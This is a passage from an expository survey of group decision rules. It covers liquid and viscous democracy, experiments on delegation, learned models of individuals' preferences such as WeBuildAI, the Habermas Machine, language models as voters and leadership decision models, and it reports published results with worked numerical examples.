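- Do no harm: as groups grow, any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting must shrink to zero.

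No local rule meets both conditions, even though the model allows people to delegate only to someone who really is more competent.

The proof works because a local rule cannot take account of what happens elsewhere in the group. To improve on direct voting, the rule must let people delegate in some situation, such as when three of their ten acquaintances are more competent than they are. When thousands of people are in that situation and the three more competent acquaintances are the same for all of them, many votes pass to those three. If each of the three is right 70 per cent of the time, all three are wrong 2.7 per cent of the time. Kahng and colleagues choose the rest of the group so that direct voting almost always succeeds, but by too small a margin to survive the loss of these votes. The 2.7 per cent chance of failure therefore remains however large the group becomes.

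Berinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis and Micha that local rules do much worse than either direct voting or a dictatorship in some extreme cases.

These are worst cases. Berinsky and colleagues study what is likely to happen. In their models, anyone can delegate to anyone, so no network sends thousands of votes to the same three people. Each person delegates with some probability, and may be more likely to choose competent delegates. The researchers prove that delegation very probably meets both conditions if the largest share of votes held by one delegate shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and if delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by a fixed amount. In two of their three models, the largest number of votes held by one delegate grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size.

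This defence assumes that people's errors are independent. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, examine what happens if people delegate and then all receive the same new information, such as a security audit. The audit may help some people and mislead others, so delegating to whoever is more competent on average can do harm.

Suppose an audit is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Nine tenths of the members are right 60 per cent of the time in either case. The rest are specialists who rely on the audit and are right 95 per cent of the time if it is accurate but only 40 per cent if it is misleading, an average of 67.5 per cent. If everybody votes, a large group is almost certain to be right in both cases, because the average member is right 58 per cent of the time even when the audit misleads the specialists. If the other members spread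 their votes evenly over the specialists, each vote is more likely to be right on average, but the group's accuracy falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 50, because it is almost certain to be wrong whenever the audit is misleading.

The safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose lets people delegate only to someone more competent in both cases. In this example, nobody could delegate to the specialists. Another rule also allows delegates who are better in one case and only slightly worse in the other, but it needs separate limits on how much weight any delegate collects.

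### Limiting a delegate's weight

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of votes one person can hold. In the example of the person who is right 80 per cent of the time, the cap would have to be very low. That person's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and everyone else's are 2 to 1, so by the log-odds formula their vote should count twice as much as anyone else's. In a group of five, one delegation to that person leaves accuracy unchanged at 83 per cent. A second gives them three of the five votes, and accuracy drops to 80 per cent.

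Kahng and colleagues designed a rule with a cap, GreedyCap, that meets both of their conditions under mild assumptions about competence. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) explains that the theory requires a cap that grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. For a million people, that square root is still below 4. Somebody also has to monitor the delegations and decide what happens to votes above the cap.

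Gölz and others suggest that people name several acceptable delegates and let the software choose among them to keep the largest weight any delegate carries as small as possible. Halpern and colleagues object that such central control would fundamentally change how liquid democracy works. Such control would also be hard to optimise, because choosing the delegations that make a group most accurate is computationally hard even when everyone's competence is known.

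Viscous democracy, the proposal by Boldi and colleagues, reduces weight without a central planner by multiplying a vote by a constant α, between 0 and 1, each time someone passes it on. Boldi and colleagues reason that people on social networks have many weak ties, and that someone who trusts their delegate may not trust their delegate's delegate. A person's weight is the sum

Σ α^(length of path)

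over every path of delegations that leads to them, including a path of length 0 for their own vote.

The choice of α can decide who has the most influence. Suppose one voter has four direct supporters, and a second has one direct supporter who also passes on six other people's votes. Their weights are 1 + 4α and 1 + α + 6α². The first voter leads by 1.8 to 1.44 when α is 0.2, but the second leads by 6.76 to 4.6 when α is 0.9. Their weights are equal when α is 0.5.

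Decay also weakens the correction for low turnout. In the four-person example, setting α to 0.5 gives about 0.73, roughly halfway between the result that ignores the absent members (0.70) and the one that represents them fully (0.75). A higher α therefore represents absent people more faithfully, but it also lets delegates become more powerful.

### What people do when they can delegate

Berinsky and colleagues tested delegation with 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50, whose members already had social ties. For each topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results, participants decided before seeing the eight questions whether to answer them all themselves or delegate them all to a named person. They later answered the delegated questions too, so the researchers could compare the result of delegation with a vote by everyone.

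Participants delegated about 47 per cent of the time, and less competent people were more likely to do so. The researchers estimated that a person who was right 43 per cent of the time had a 61 per cent chance of delegating, compared with 36 per cent for someone who was right 88 per cent of the time. More competent people also received more delegations. In one experiment a single person received over half the votes, but the researchers found no evidence of concentrated power in 31 of the 32 cases they checked.

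Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation made the groups more likely to find the truth. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, point out that the improvement over universal voting was not statistically significant. Their own experiments also compare delegation with abstention, a simpler option in which someone who knows little can stay out of the vote. Abstention increases the influence of everyone who remains without giving any one person extra votes.

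Their paper uses "direct democracy" for majority voting in which people may abstain, and "majority voting" for a vote in which everyone takes part. Both give each person who votes the same weight. In their model, experts are right 70 per cent of the time and everyone else somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent. Members know their own accuracy and who the experts are. The chances of a correct decision are:

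| Rule | 5 people, 1 expert | 15 people, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |

Mooers and colleagues prove that some amount of delegation can always improve on universal voting in this model, provided there are at least two non-experts. But the gains are small and depend on limiting delegation. In the group of five, only people who are right less than about 54 per cent of the time should delegate, which is roughly one non-expert in five. If all four non-experts delegate, accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

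The first experiment followed this model closely. Over repeated rounds, 300 participants decided which of two boxes contained a prize, using a private message whose accuracy they knew. They delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as the theory recommends, but abstained about as often as it recommends.

The second experiment, with 550 people online, removed the exact probabilities. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots for one second and judged whether some of the dots were drifting left or right. The software treated the participants with the best recent results as experts. Delegation was again much more common than abstention. Participants also overestimated how often experts were right, putting it at 71 per cent for the groups of 5 and 15 when the true figure was 63 per cent. These beliefs do not explain the gap, because delegation remained much more common after the researchers took them into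 account.

The rules usually produced the same decision, so there were few disagreements from which to judge them. The researchers therefore drew repeatedly on the participants' recorded choices to simulate each experiment 100,000 times. In each simulated experiment, they looked only at the decisions on which two rules disagreed and noted which rule was right more often. Universal voting came out ahead in these shares of the simulated experiments:

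| Experiment | Group size | Ahead of delegation | Ahead of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots | 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots | 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots | 125 | 95% | 48% |

When universal voting and delegation disagreed in groups of five, the most likely estimate is that universal voting was right about 54 per cent of the time and delegation 46 per cent. They disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so these groups made roughly two fewer correct decisions in a hundred under delegation. The 70 per cent in the first row does not measure how often universal voting was right in these disagreements, and it averages two versions of the experiment that gave quite different results, 85 and 55 per cent. The dots experiment provides stronger evidence against delegation, although it included only one group of 125.

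These were expert problems with two possible answers, and the software assigned delegated votes to experts at random. The results do not show how well delegates represent people on value problems, or whether people would choose better delegates among colleagues they know.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people delegate too much because they compare only themselves with the expert. If someone is right 55 per cent of the time and the expert is right 70 per cent of the time, delegating is a good choice when nobody else does it, but the group loses an independent judgement each time someone delegates. Someone deciding whether to abstain has to consider instead who will be left to vote. In groups of five, 37 per cent of participants who were right at least 65 per cent of the time delegated when they could, but only 9 per cent abstained.

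A decision support system could warn people by showing how many others have delegated. Participants in the boxes experiment received that number after each round, or after each round in which delegation counted, but it had almost no effect on what they did in the next round.

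## What changes when an AI system predicts, mediates or supplies the rankings?

When a member is absent, delegation substitutes another person's ranking, while an AI system can substitute a prediction of the ranking the member would have submitted. AI systems can also write the options that a group ranks, or submit rankings of their own. The counting rule may stay the same in all these cases, but some of the rankings or options no longer come from people.

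### Virtual democracy

In virtual democracy, people judge a set of sample problems, and software learns a model of each person from their answers. For every new problem, the software uses the models to predict each person's vote and combines the predicted votes. This method suits a group that faces the same kind of problem too often to hold a vote each time.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, a dispatcher at the charity picks an organisation to receive it and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, dispatchers handled over 100 donations each. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time but favours wealthier areas, where more of the donors are. Deciding how much extra driving to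 accept in order to serve poorer neighbourhoods is a value problem.

The researchers built 23 models: three for the charity's employees, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed on factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Each answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. The software used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Each person's model multiplies a recipient's factors by that person's weights, adds the results, and ranks the recipients by their totals.

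Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. Ten then chose the learned model over their own rule, and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83 per cent of their answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten rules matched 78 per cent. Guessing would have matched half. Some models were poor despite these averages, including one learned model that matched only 56 per cent.

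Predicting a person's ranking also requires that the ranking be stable. One employee favoured short journeys when she compared pairs, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical. Another participant preferred the rule he had written, although it matched fewer of his answers, because he thought policy should follow from principles. For these two people, the ranking that counted as theirs depended partly on how the researchers asked the question.

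All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46 per cent of the weight to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The software divides each share equally within its group, so an employee has about five times the weight of someone from a recipient organisation and eight times that of a donor. The system therefore takes a weighted vote using models of representatives. The people who eat the food had no models, and the staff of recipient organisations spoke for them.

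The software combines the 23 rankings with a weighted Borda count and shows the dispatcher the top twelve recipients. A person still makes the selection, as almost all participants wanted. One employee said that a computer will never know that somebody at a particular place loves peaches and makes peach pies.

The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. In the table, a Gini index of 0 means every recipient got the same number of donations, and 100 means one recipient got them all.

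| Measure | Dispatchers | Models' combined ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system did better on both aims, but the simulation included only some of the practical constraints dispatchers faced. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from the voting. Dispatchers tended to remember recipients they had used recently, so any program that considered the whole list would probably have spread donations more evenly. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32.

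Building the models also helped the employees discover that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Which rules tolerate prediction errors?

A rule for virtual democracy should return the same ranking from members' predicted rankings as from their true ones. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, prove that Borda does this when the gaps between solutions are large enough. They also prove that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities can fail to do so, even when the majorities are large.

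They adapt the Mallows model of people's errors on expert problems by giving each person a true ranking of their own. A prediction at Kendall distance d from that ranking has a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1 and a higher φ means more errors. Two solutions that are neighbours in the true ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ). If one solution is in first place and another is in place k, the probability is

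k / (1 − φ^k) − (k − 1) / (1 − φ^(k−1))

Kahng and colleagues estimate that the food-rescue models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the compared alternatives were in the ranking. If they were all neighbours, φ is 0.11. If they were typically in first and tenth place, φ is about 0.72, and the models order neighbours correctly only 58 per cent of the time.

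Suppose 1,000 people rank three solutions. Of these, 550 rank them A, B, C and 450 rank them B, C, A. The software orders neighbours correctly 80 per cent of the time, so φ is 0.25, and it orders the first and last solutions correctly 91 per cent of the time. On average, the counts are:

| Count | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| People who rank A above B | 550 | 479 |
| People who rank A above C | 550 | 593 |
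| People who rank B above C | 1,000 | 800 |
| Borda score of A | 1,100 | 1,071 |
| Borda score of B | 1,450 | 1,321 |
| Borda score of C | 450 | 607 |

The true majority ranking is A, B, C. When predictions are used, the majority ranking becomes B, A, C, because A loses its majority over B about 97 per cent of the time. The Borda count gives B, A, C with both the true and the predicted rankings.

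The errors hurt A because its supporters rank it just above B, so a mistake easily reverses the two, while its opponents rank it two places below B, so a reversal is rare. Pairwise majority counts a swap of neighbours as a whole vote lost, just as if the voter had moved A from the top of the list to the bottom. Under Borda, A loses one point from the same swap. Kahng and colleagues' proof uses a longer version of this profile and covers every rule that returns the majority ranking when there is no cycle, including Kemeny, Schulze and Copeland.

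For Borda, they prove that if the average scores of two solutions differ by enough, the chance that errors reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of people grows. The required gap grows only slightly faster than k. They also simulated 100 voters and 40 solutions. When all the true rankings clustered around a single order, Borda made no mistakes with φ at 0.3 or below. With φ at 0.9, it often reversed solutions with nearly equal scores, but rarely those with scores far apart.

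Borda's robustness is a reason to choose it only if the group would also accept its result in an ordinary vote. In the example, a group that believes in majority rule wants A first, but Borda would not put A first even with perfect predictions.

The proof also assumes that the errors in predicting different people's rankings are independent. The food-rescue models all used the same eight factors. If a missing factor matters to everyone, such as whether a recipient has room in its fridge, all the models will rank the same recipients wrongly, and adding more people will not cancel the error.

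### One model for everyone

Another approach is to combine people's models into a single model in advance and use it for every decision. Kahng and colleagues describe an earlier system that did this for self-driving cars, based on 1.3 million voters. A car in an emergency has no time to run a million models, so the designers summarised them in one, possibly losing much accuracy. Because of how that summary was structured, almost all reasonable voting rules gave the same result.

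Developers of language models often pool people's judgements even earlier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains one model on all the comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that this largely avoids the question of how to combine conflicting preferences, and cites research showing that the method can give minorities too little weight. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats the people who give feedback as representatives, like a jury. If the developer samples people and questions at random, a large enough sample gives nearly the same result as asking everyone every question, though a more flexible model needs a larger sample.

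Even when a developer knows each person's priorities exactly, averaging them can shut out a minority. *The End Justifies the Mean* proposes the angular mean as a remedy. If a recipient's score depends on two factors, each person's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and only the arrow's direction affects the ranking. The ordinary average adds the arrows up, so those that point in nearly opposite directions largely cancel. The angular mean is instead the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows.

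If the factors vary evenly in every direction, two people whose arrows are t degrees apart agree on a share 1 − t/180 of all pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of a group has one arrow, 40 per cent has another, and the two are 170 degrees apart:

| Method | Angle from the majority's arrow | Pairs on which the majority agrees with the result | Pairs on which the minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 19° | 90% | 16% |
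| Angular mean | 68° | 62% | 43% |

The paper proves that, when the factors vary evenly in this way, ranking by the angular mean agrees with each group on at least that group's share of the pairs in the long run. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this for every individual list of recipients, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as lists get longer.

The researchers tested five methods on three sets of real preferences, including the food-rescue data. People's priorities in the original data were so similar that every method easily gave everyone a proportional share. The methods' results differed only when the researchers selected groups of people who disagreed more. The angular mean then did much better than the ordinary average and often better than Borda. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule did best, because it can adjust to each list of options. A charity whose members broadly agree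 can therefore use the simplest method, but it would first need to check their models to see whether they agree.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study voting rules that share out a series of decisions proportionally. If 51 per cent of voters always agree, ordinary majority voting gives them every decision. The rules in the paper give a fifth of the voters at least a fifth of the decisions if they always agree on an option. The researchers trained one model per country on people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and had the models vote. When the models disagreed enough for the method to matter, the results were much fairer than those of a single model trained on an equal number of answers from every country. But each country still has a single model for millions of people, so a minority spread across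 many countries could still lose everywhere.

Wojtowicz and colleagues return to random dictatorship, under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. They show that if people's preferences are weighted sums of known factors, a single model can reproduce the method's average effects by choosing between options with suitable probabilities. The main objection to random dictatorship was that a firm building one sawmill draws a dictator only once. A system that makes thousands of small decisions draws thousands of times, so people's influence has a chance to even out.

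### The Habermas Machine

Prediction plays a smaller part when people are available to rank the options themselves but need help to write them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system for this purpose at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works with small groups, usually of five people, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

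1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements intended to express the group's common ground.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The software combines these predictions by the Schulze method and keeps the winner.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several statements. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze method again picks the winner.
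5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Everyone's ranking has equal weight in both counts, but the first count uses predicted rankings, and the members never see the drafts it eliminates. The researchers chose the Schulze method partly because it resists vote-splitting, so if the model drafts two nearly identical statements, they don't lose to a third by dividing their supporters.

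The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The result does not show that the machine would outperform professional mediators, because none took part.

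In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might favour whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements were written without regard to the criticisms. Members ranked those lower, which suggests that the criticisms improved the statements.

The discussions also changed people's opinions. The gap between the percentages for and against a proposal widened by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But mediation itself may matter more than the machine. The LessWrong post *Habermas Machine* points out that human mediators increased agreement by about as much, a pattern Tessler and colleagues found in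 the rounds that the human mediators won.

The researchers also estimated whose views the statements reflected, by converting the texts into numbers that represent their meaning. Minorities made up an average of 29 per cent of a divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

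Two hundred people chosen to resemble the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for imprisoning fewer people rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for an easier asylum policy from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Separate groups often moved in the same direction, which could mean that the arguments on one side were better or that the machine's statements favoured that side. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the changes in opinion, but a test on a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

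The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement. Some critics also question its purpose. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation* examines the norms and values built into the system's design and what they imply for democracy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Group members write to the software and never talk to each other, which protects them from pressure but gives them no chance to get to know the people they disagree with.

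### Who writes the options?

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of a Habermas Machine group rank four statements at a time, each of which has beaten 15 others in a simulated vote. The members therefore see only 4 of 64 drafts. If they dislike all four, they can only criticise the winner and hope for a better revision.

Chooi and colleagues also object to the counting method, Schulze, because it lets a narrow majority override everybody else, which makes it poorly suited to finding common ground. They propose choosing the winner from the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core contains every statement that no group can block. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same large set of alternatives to it, and a larger group needs a smaller set. For instance, 30 per cent of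 the people can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70 per cent of the statements to it.

In the nine-person example, five people prefer both B and C to A. They can block A because B and C are two thirds of the solutions, and a group of five needs more than four ninths. The other four people rank A, B, C. They can block C because they prefer A and B to it, and a group of four needs more than five ninths. No group can block B, so B is the only solution in the core.

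Chooi and colleagues give an example in which a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under the Schulze method. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1 per cent of voters that prefers the neutral statements can block the insult.

But the veto core gives whoever writes the drafts a different kind of power. Suppose the software writes ten versions of A in the nine-person example, and only one each of B and C. The four people who like A best prefer ten of the twelve drafts to B, far more than the five ninths they need to block it. The five who oppose A prefer only two of the twelve drafts to it, too few to block every version. The core then contains only versions of A, which most of the group ranks last. The Schulze method would still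 choose B, however many versions of A the software wrote.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One of their suggestions is to pick a member at random, draft a statement from that person's point of view, and repeat. This ties the number of drafts for each view to the number of people who hold it. Members could also check the software by comparing the drafts with their own opinions.

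A language model can also write one compromise directly, without a vote. Chooi and colleagues tested this with invented people, or personas. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote a statement for each of 100 personas and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona might. The researchers scored a chosen statement by how much they had to relax the veto rule before nobody could block it, so 0 per cent is best. The methods that chose or wrote the statement worked from a sample of 20 personas, and the results on abortion were:

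| Method | Mixed personas | Conservative personas only |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on vetoes | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Language model, given only the topic | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Language model, given 20 statements | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| Language model, given the statements and rankings | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Language model, given descriptions of the personas | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Statement picked at random | 6.1% | 17.5% |

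The language model wrote good compromises for mixed personas, even without information about them. For conservative personas, most of its statements were worse than a random choice. The researchers had expected this because developers train such models to suit the general population. Abortion was an extreme case, and the gap was much smaller on most other topics. A trade union or religious charity may be as one-sided as the conservative personas, so it should not assume that a fluent compromise reflects its members' views.

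### Language models as voters

The voters in this experiment were personas. No person submitted a ranking or could say whether gpt-5-mini had ranked the statements correctly. The food-rescue researchers, by contrast, could compare each model with the answers of the person it represented. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* cites two projects, from 2023 and 2024, in which language models represent individuals' judgements, but notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation.

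Language models that vote as people's delegates can't be judged by overall accuracy alone. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group supports X and 40 per cent supports Y, and the delegates predict 80 per cent of the votes correctly. If they are wrong equally often about each side's supporters, X gets 56 per cent of the predicted votes and still wins. But if they are wrong about 30 per cent of X's supporters and only 5 per cent of Y's, their accuracy is still 80 per cent, and X loses with 44 per cent. Tests should therefore report the error rate for each side separately. Comparing the predicted total with a real vote by a random sample of members would also reveal the problem.

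Chooi and colleagues' experiment also allows a comparison of counting rules among language-model voters. Because each statement came from one persona, picking a statement at random resembles a random dictatorship. Averaged over the six topics, the scores for mixed personas were:

| Rule | How far the researchers had to relax the veto rule |
|---|---|
| Rule based on vetoes | 0.05% |
| Borda | 0.26% |
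| Schulze | 0.47% |
| Instant runoff | 1.3% |
| Random statement | 1.8% |
| Plurality | 3.4% |

Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. With many statements and few voters, a statement that most voters dislike can win with a handful of first choices. The veto-based rule came first partly because the test measures what that rule is designed to achieve. Borda's good result is more informative. The familiar rules also finished in a similar order on collections of real rankings, with Borda best and plurality worst. These scores measure how acceptable a statement is, so they do not show which rule would help a team of AI systems find a correct answer.

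On an expert problem, the main difficulty is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If each copy's errors were independent, a majority of several copies would be far more reliable than one. Now suppose instead that three quarters of the questions are easy for the model, which gets 95 per cent of them right, and that the rest mislead it, so that it gets only 35 per cent of those right. Its average is still 80 per cent, but voting no longer helps:

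| Number of copies | Independent errors | Some questions mislead every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 79% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 75% |

The extra copies remove occasional slips on easy questions and occasional lucky answers on misleading ones. A large majority among the copies is therefore not reliable evidence that they are right. Changing the counting rule cannot fix this, because every copy supplies the same wrong evidence. The group needs sources that fail on different questions, such as models with different training data, people with direct experience, or a physical test.

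Shapley and Grofman's advice to treat related voters as a bloc, with a single weight based on the bloc's accuracy, also applies to copies of an AI system. If each copy gets its own vote, whoever runs the software can gain influence by starting more copies. For example, in a committee of eight people and nine copies that always submit the same ranking, pairwise majority always returns the copies' ranking. If we count the copies as one voter, that voter is a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though each person and each copy has equal weight.

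Chandak and colleagues suggest a different way to combine models. A language model writes a text piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces at each step. Several models' probabilities could count as votes, and a proportional rule could divide influence over the whole text among the models. This could help to draft a compromise between models that represent different people. Proportionality has less appeal for a factual report, as it does for any expert problem.

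An AI system that only counts votes is not a dictator, however complicated its software, because its result depends on the rankings people submit. A language model that reads everyone's rankings and writes a compromise is formally a rule for combining rankings, though nobody can state it in advance or check that it treats people equally. But if an organisation always adopts the AI system's own ranking, the system is a dictator in the technical sense, even if it consults everyone first.

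## How can a group choose the rule for a decision?

Three published guides match decisions to rules using different criteria. Rodriguez bases the choice on the kind of problem the group faces. In their model of leadership, Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton base it on what the leader knows and whether the members will carry out the decision. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh the effort of reaching agreement against the harm of being overruled.

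### Rodriguez's ratings

Rodriguez rates four rules with arrows, up for suitable and down for unsuitable, and doubles an arrow for emphasis:

| Rule | Many problems and subjects | Expert problems | Value problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct democracy | ↓ | ⇓ | ↑ |
| One-step delegation | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |
| Many-step delegation | ⇑ | ⇑ | ⇑ |
| Dictatorship | ⇓ | ↑ | ⇓ |

Direct democracy gets an upward arrow only for value problems, where giving members equal weight may be an advantage. Its other ratings are low because members have no influence on problems they skip and the software has no way to identify which members know more.

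Delegation lets members divide the work. On expert problems, Rodriguez expects people who know little to abstain, which removes their errors from the count and passes their weight to someone they think competent. Many-step delegation rates higher than one-step because it also counts the trust that a person's supporters receive.

The paper says it will give a reason for every arrow, but its passage on dictatorship explains only how the rule works. The reasons for dictatorship's arrows are probably that one person cannot study every problem, may know the most about some of them, and may want something different from the rest of the group. The upward arrow for expert problems is justified only if the group picks the right person.

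These ratings rest on argument rather than measurement. The only test Rodriguez cites is a simulation of many-step delegation on value problems, in which the researchers derived trust from similarity of opinion. Later work gives reasons to doubt the double arrows in the row for many-step delegation, because votes can pile up on a few delegates and people may delegate too much. The rules in the first three rows give identical results whenever everyone votes, so a committee of nine with full attendance in effect has only two rules to choose between.

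### When should a leader decide alone?

The table has no column for urgency or for whether people will cooperate with the result. Both matter in the Vroom-Yetton model, which dates from the early 1970s and offers a leader five procedures:

1. Decide alone, using the information at hand.
2. Get specific facts from the members, then decide alone.
3. Discuss the problem with members one at a time, then decide.
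4. Discuss it with the members as a group, then decide.
5. Work with the group towards a decision that everyone can support.

Under the first four, the leader's ranking always becomes the group's, so they are all dictatorships in Arrow's sense, however much the leader consults the members. Only the fifth gives the members' rankings any weight of their own. It aims at consensus but doesn't specify how to combine rankings if the members still disagree.

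The leader rules out procedures by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. "Quality" means that some solutions would serve the organisation better than others, and "acceptance" means that the decision will work only if the members support it.

| Situation | Procedures ruled out |
|---|---|
| Quality matters, and the leader lacks information | 1 |
| The same, and the problem is also unstructured | 1, 2, 3 |
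| Quality matters, and members do not share the organisation's goals | 5 |
| Acceptance matters, and members might reject the leader's own decision | 1, 2 |
| The same, and members are likely to disagree with each other | 1, 2, 3 |
| Acceptance matters and is in doubt, but quality does not matter | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Acceptance matters and is in doubt, quality matters, and members share the organisation's goals | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

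If more than one procedure remains, one version of the model recommends the quickest, while another favours participation regardless of time, because members learn from taking part. Decision Making for Leaders' *The Historical Background of Expert System* describes an early device for applying the model. Peter Fuss, a director at Bell Labs who had taken Vroom's course, built a handheld box with eight switches for the features of the situation and five lights for the procedures.

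The model allows only the fifth procedure when a department is choosing where to hold its annual dinner, because no restaurant is better for the firm and people who dislike the choice might stay at home. If a manager has three quotes for a roof repair but does not know how long each repair would last, the first row rules out deciding without asking anyone. If nobody else's cooperation matters, a manager using the quick version would get the facts from a roofer and then decide.

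### Does the leadership model work?

Vroom asked people in charge to describe one successful decision they had made and one clear failure, and eventually collected over a thousand cases. No leadership style was simply better than the rest, which conflicted with advice at the time that managers should always involve their staff. According to Decision Making for Leaders, six later studies by different investigators found that decisions consistent with the model were about twice as likely to succeed as other decisions.

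That ratio can exaggerate the benefit if a study asks each manager for one success and one failure, because half the cases are then failures by design. Suppose a study collects 100 of each, and 75 of the 120 decisions that fit the model succeeded, compared with 25 of the 80 that did not fit. The success rates are about 63 and 31 per cent, a ratio of two to one. Suppose also that 80 per cent of managers' ordinary decisions succeed, and that successes and failures fit the model as often as they did in the study. The success rates for ordinary decisions are then about 87 and 65 per cent, so following the model still looks worthwhile but no longer doubles the chance of success.

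Memory is a more serious problem. A manager who knows that a decision failed may remember consulting too few people, or may judge in hindsight that acceptance was important. In one experiment, leaders who heard that their group had performed well described their behaviour in ways that fitted their ideas of effective leadership. Studies that rely on managers' own accounts are therefore likely to make the model look more valid than it is.

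In *Leadership Decision-Making*, Margerison and Glube (1979) compared leaders at sites with similar technology, tasks and levels of hierarchy. Leaders who agreed more closely with the model had more productive workers, who were also more satisfied with their supervision. This evidence goes beyond managers' stories about single decisions, but it does not show that the model caused the difference, because good managers may tend to agree with it.

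Ettling and Jago (1988) report in *Participation Under Conditions of Conflict* that earlier research had supported every individual rule except the conflict rule, which requires members to meet when they are likely to disagree. This exception matters for group decision support because groups need a rule mainly when their members disagree.

In almost half of a typical set of situations, the original model ruled out no procedures. It also treated all the remaining procedures as equally good. In 1988 Vroom and Arthur Jago replaced the yes-or-no rules with equations that accept degrees of importance and estimate each procedure's effects on quality, acceptance, time and learning. The equations always favour some procedure, but solving them requires a computer.

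### What does agreement cost?

The Vroom-Yetton model describes the choice of rule from the leader's point of view. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider an ordinary member who will have to live with many future decisions. They ask how many members should have to agree before the group can act.

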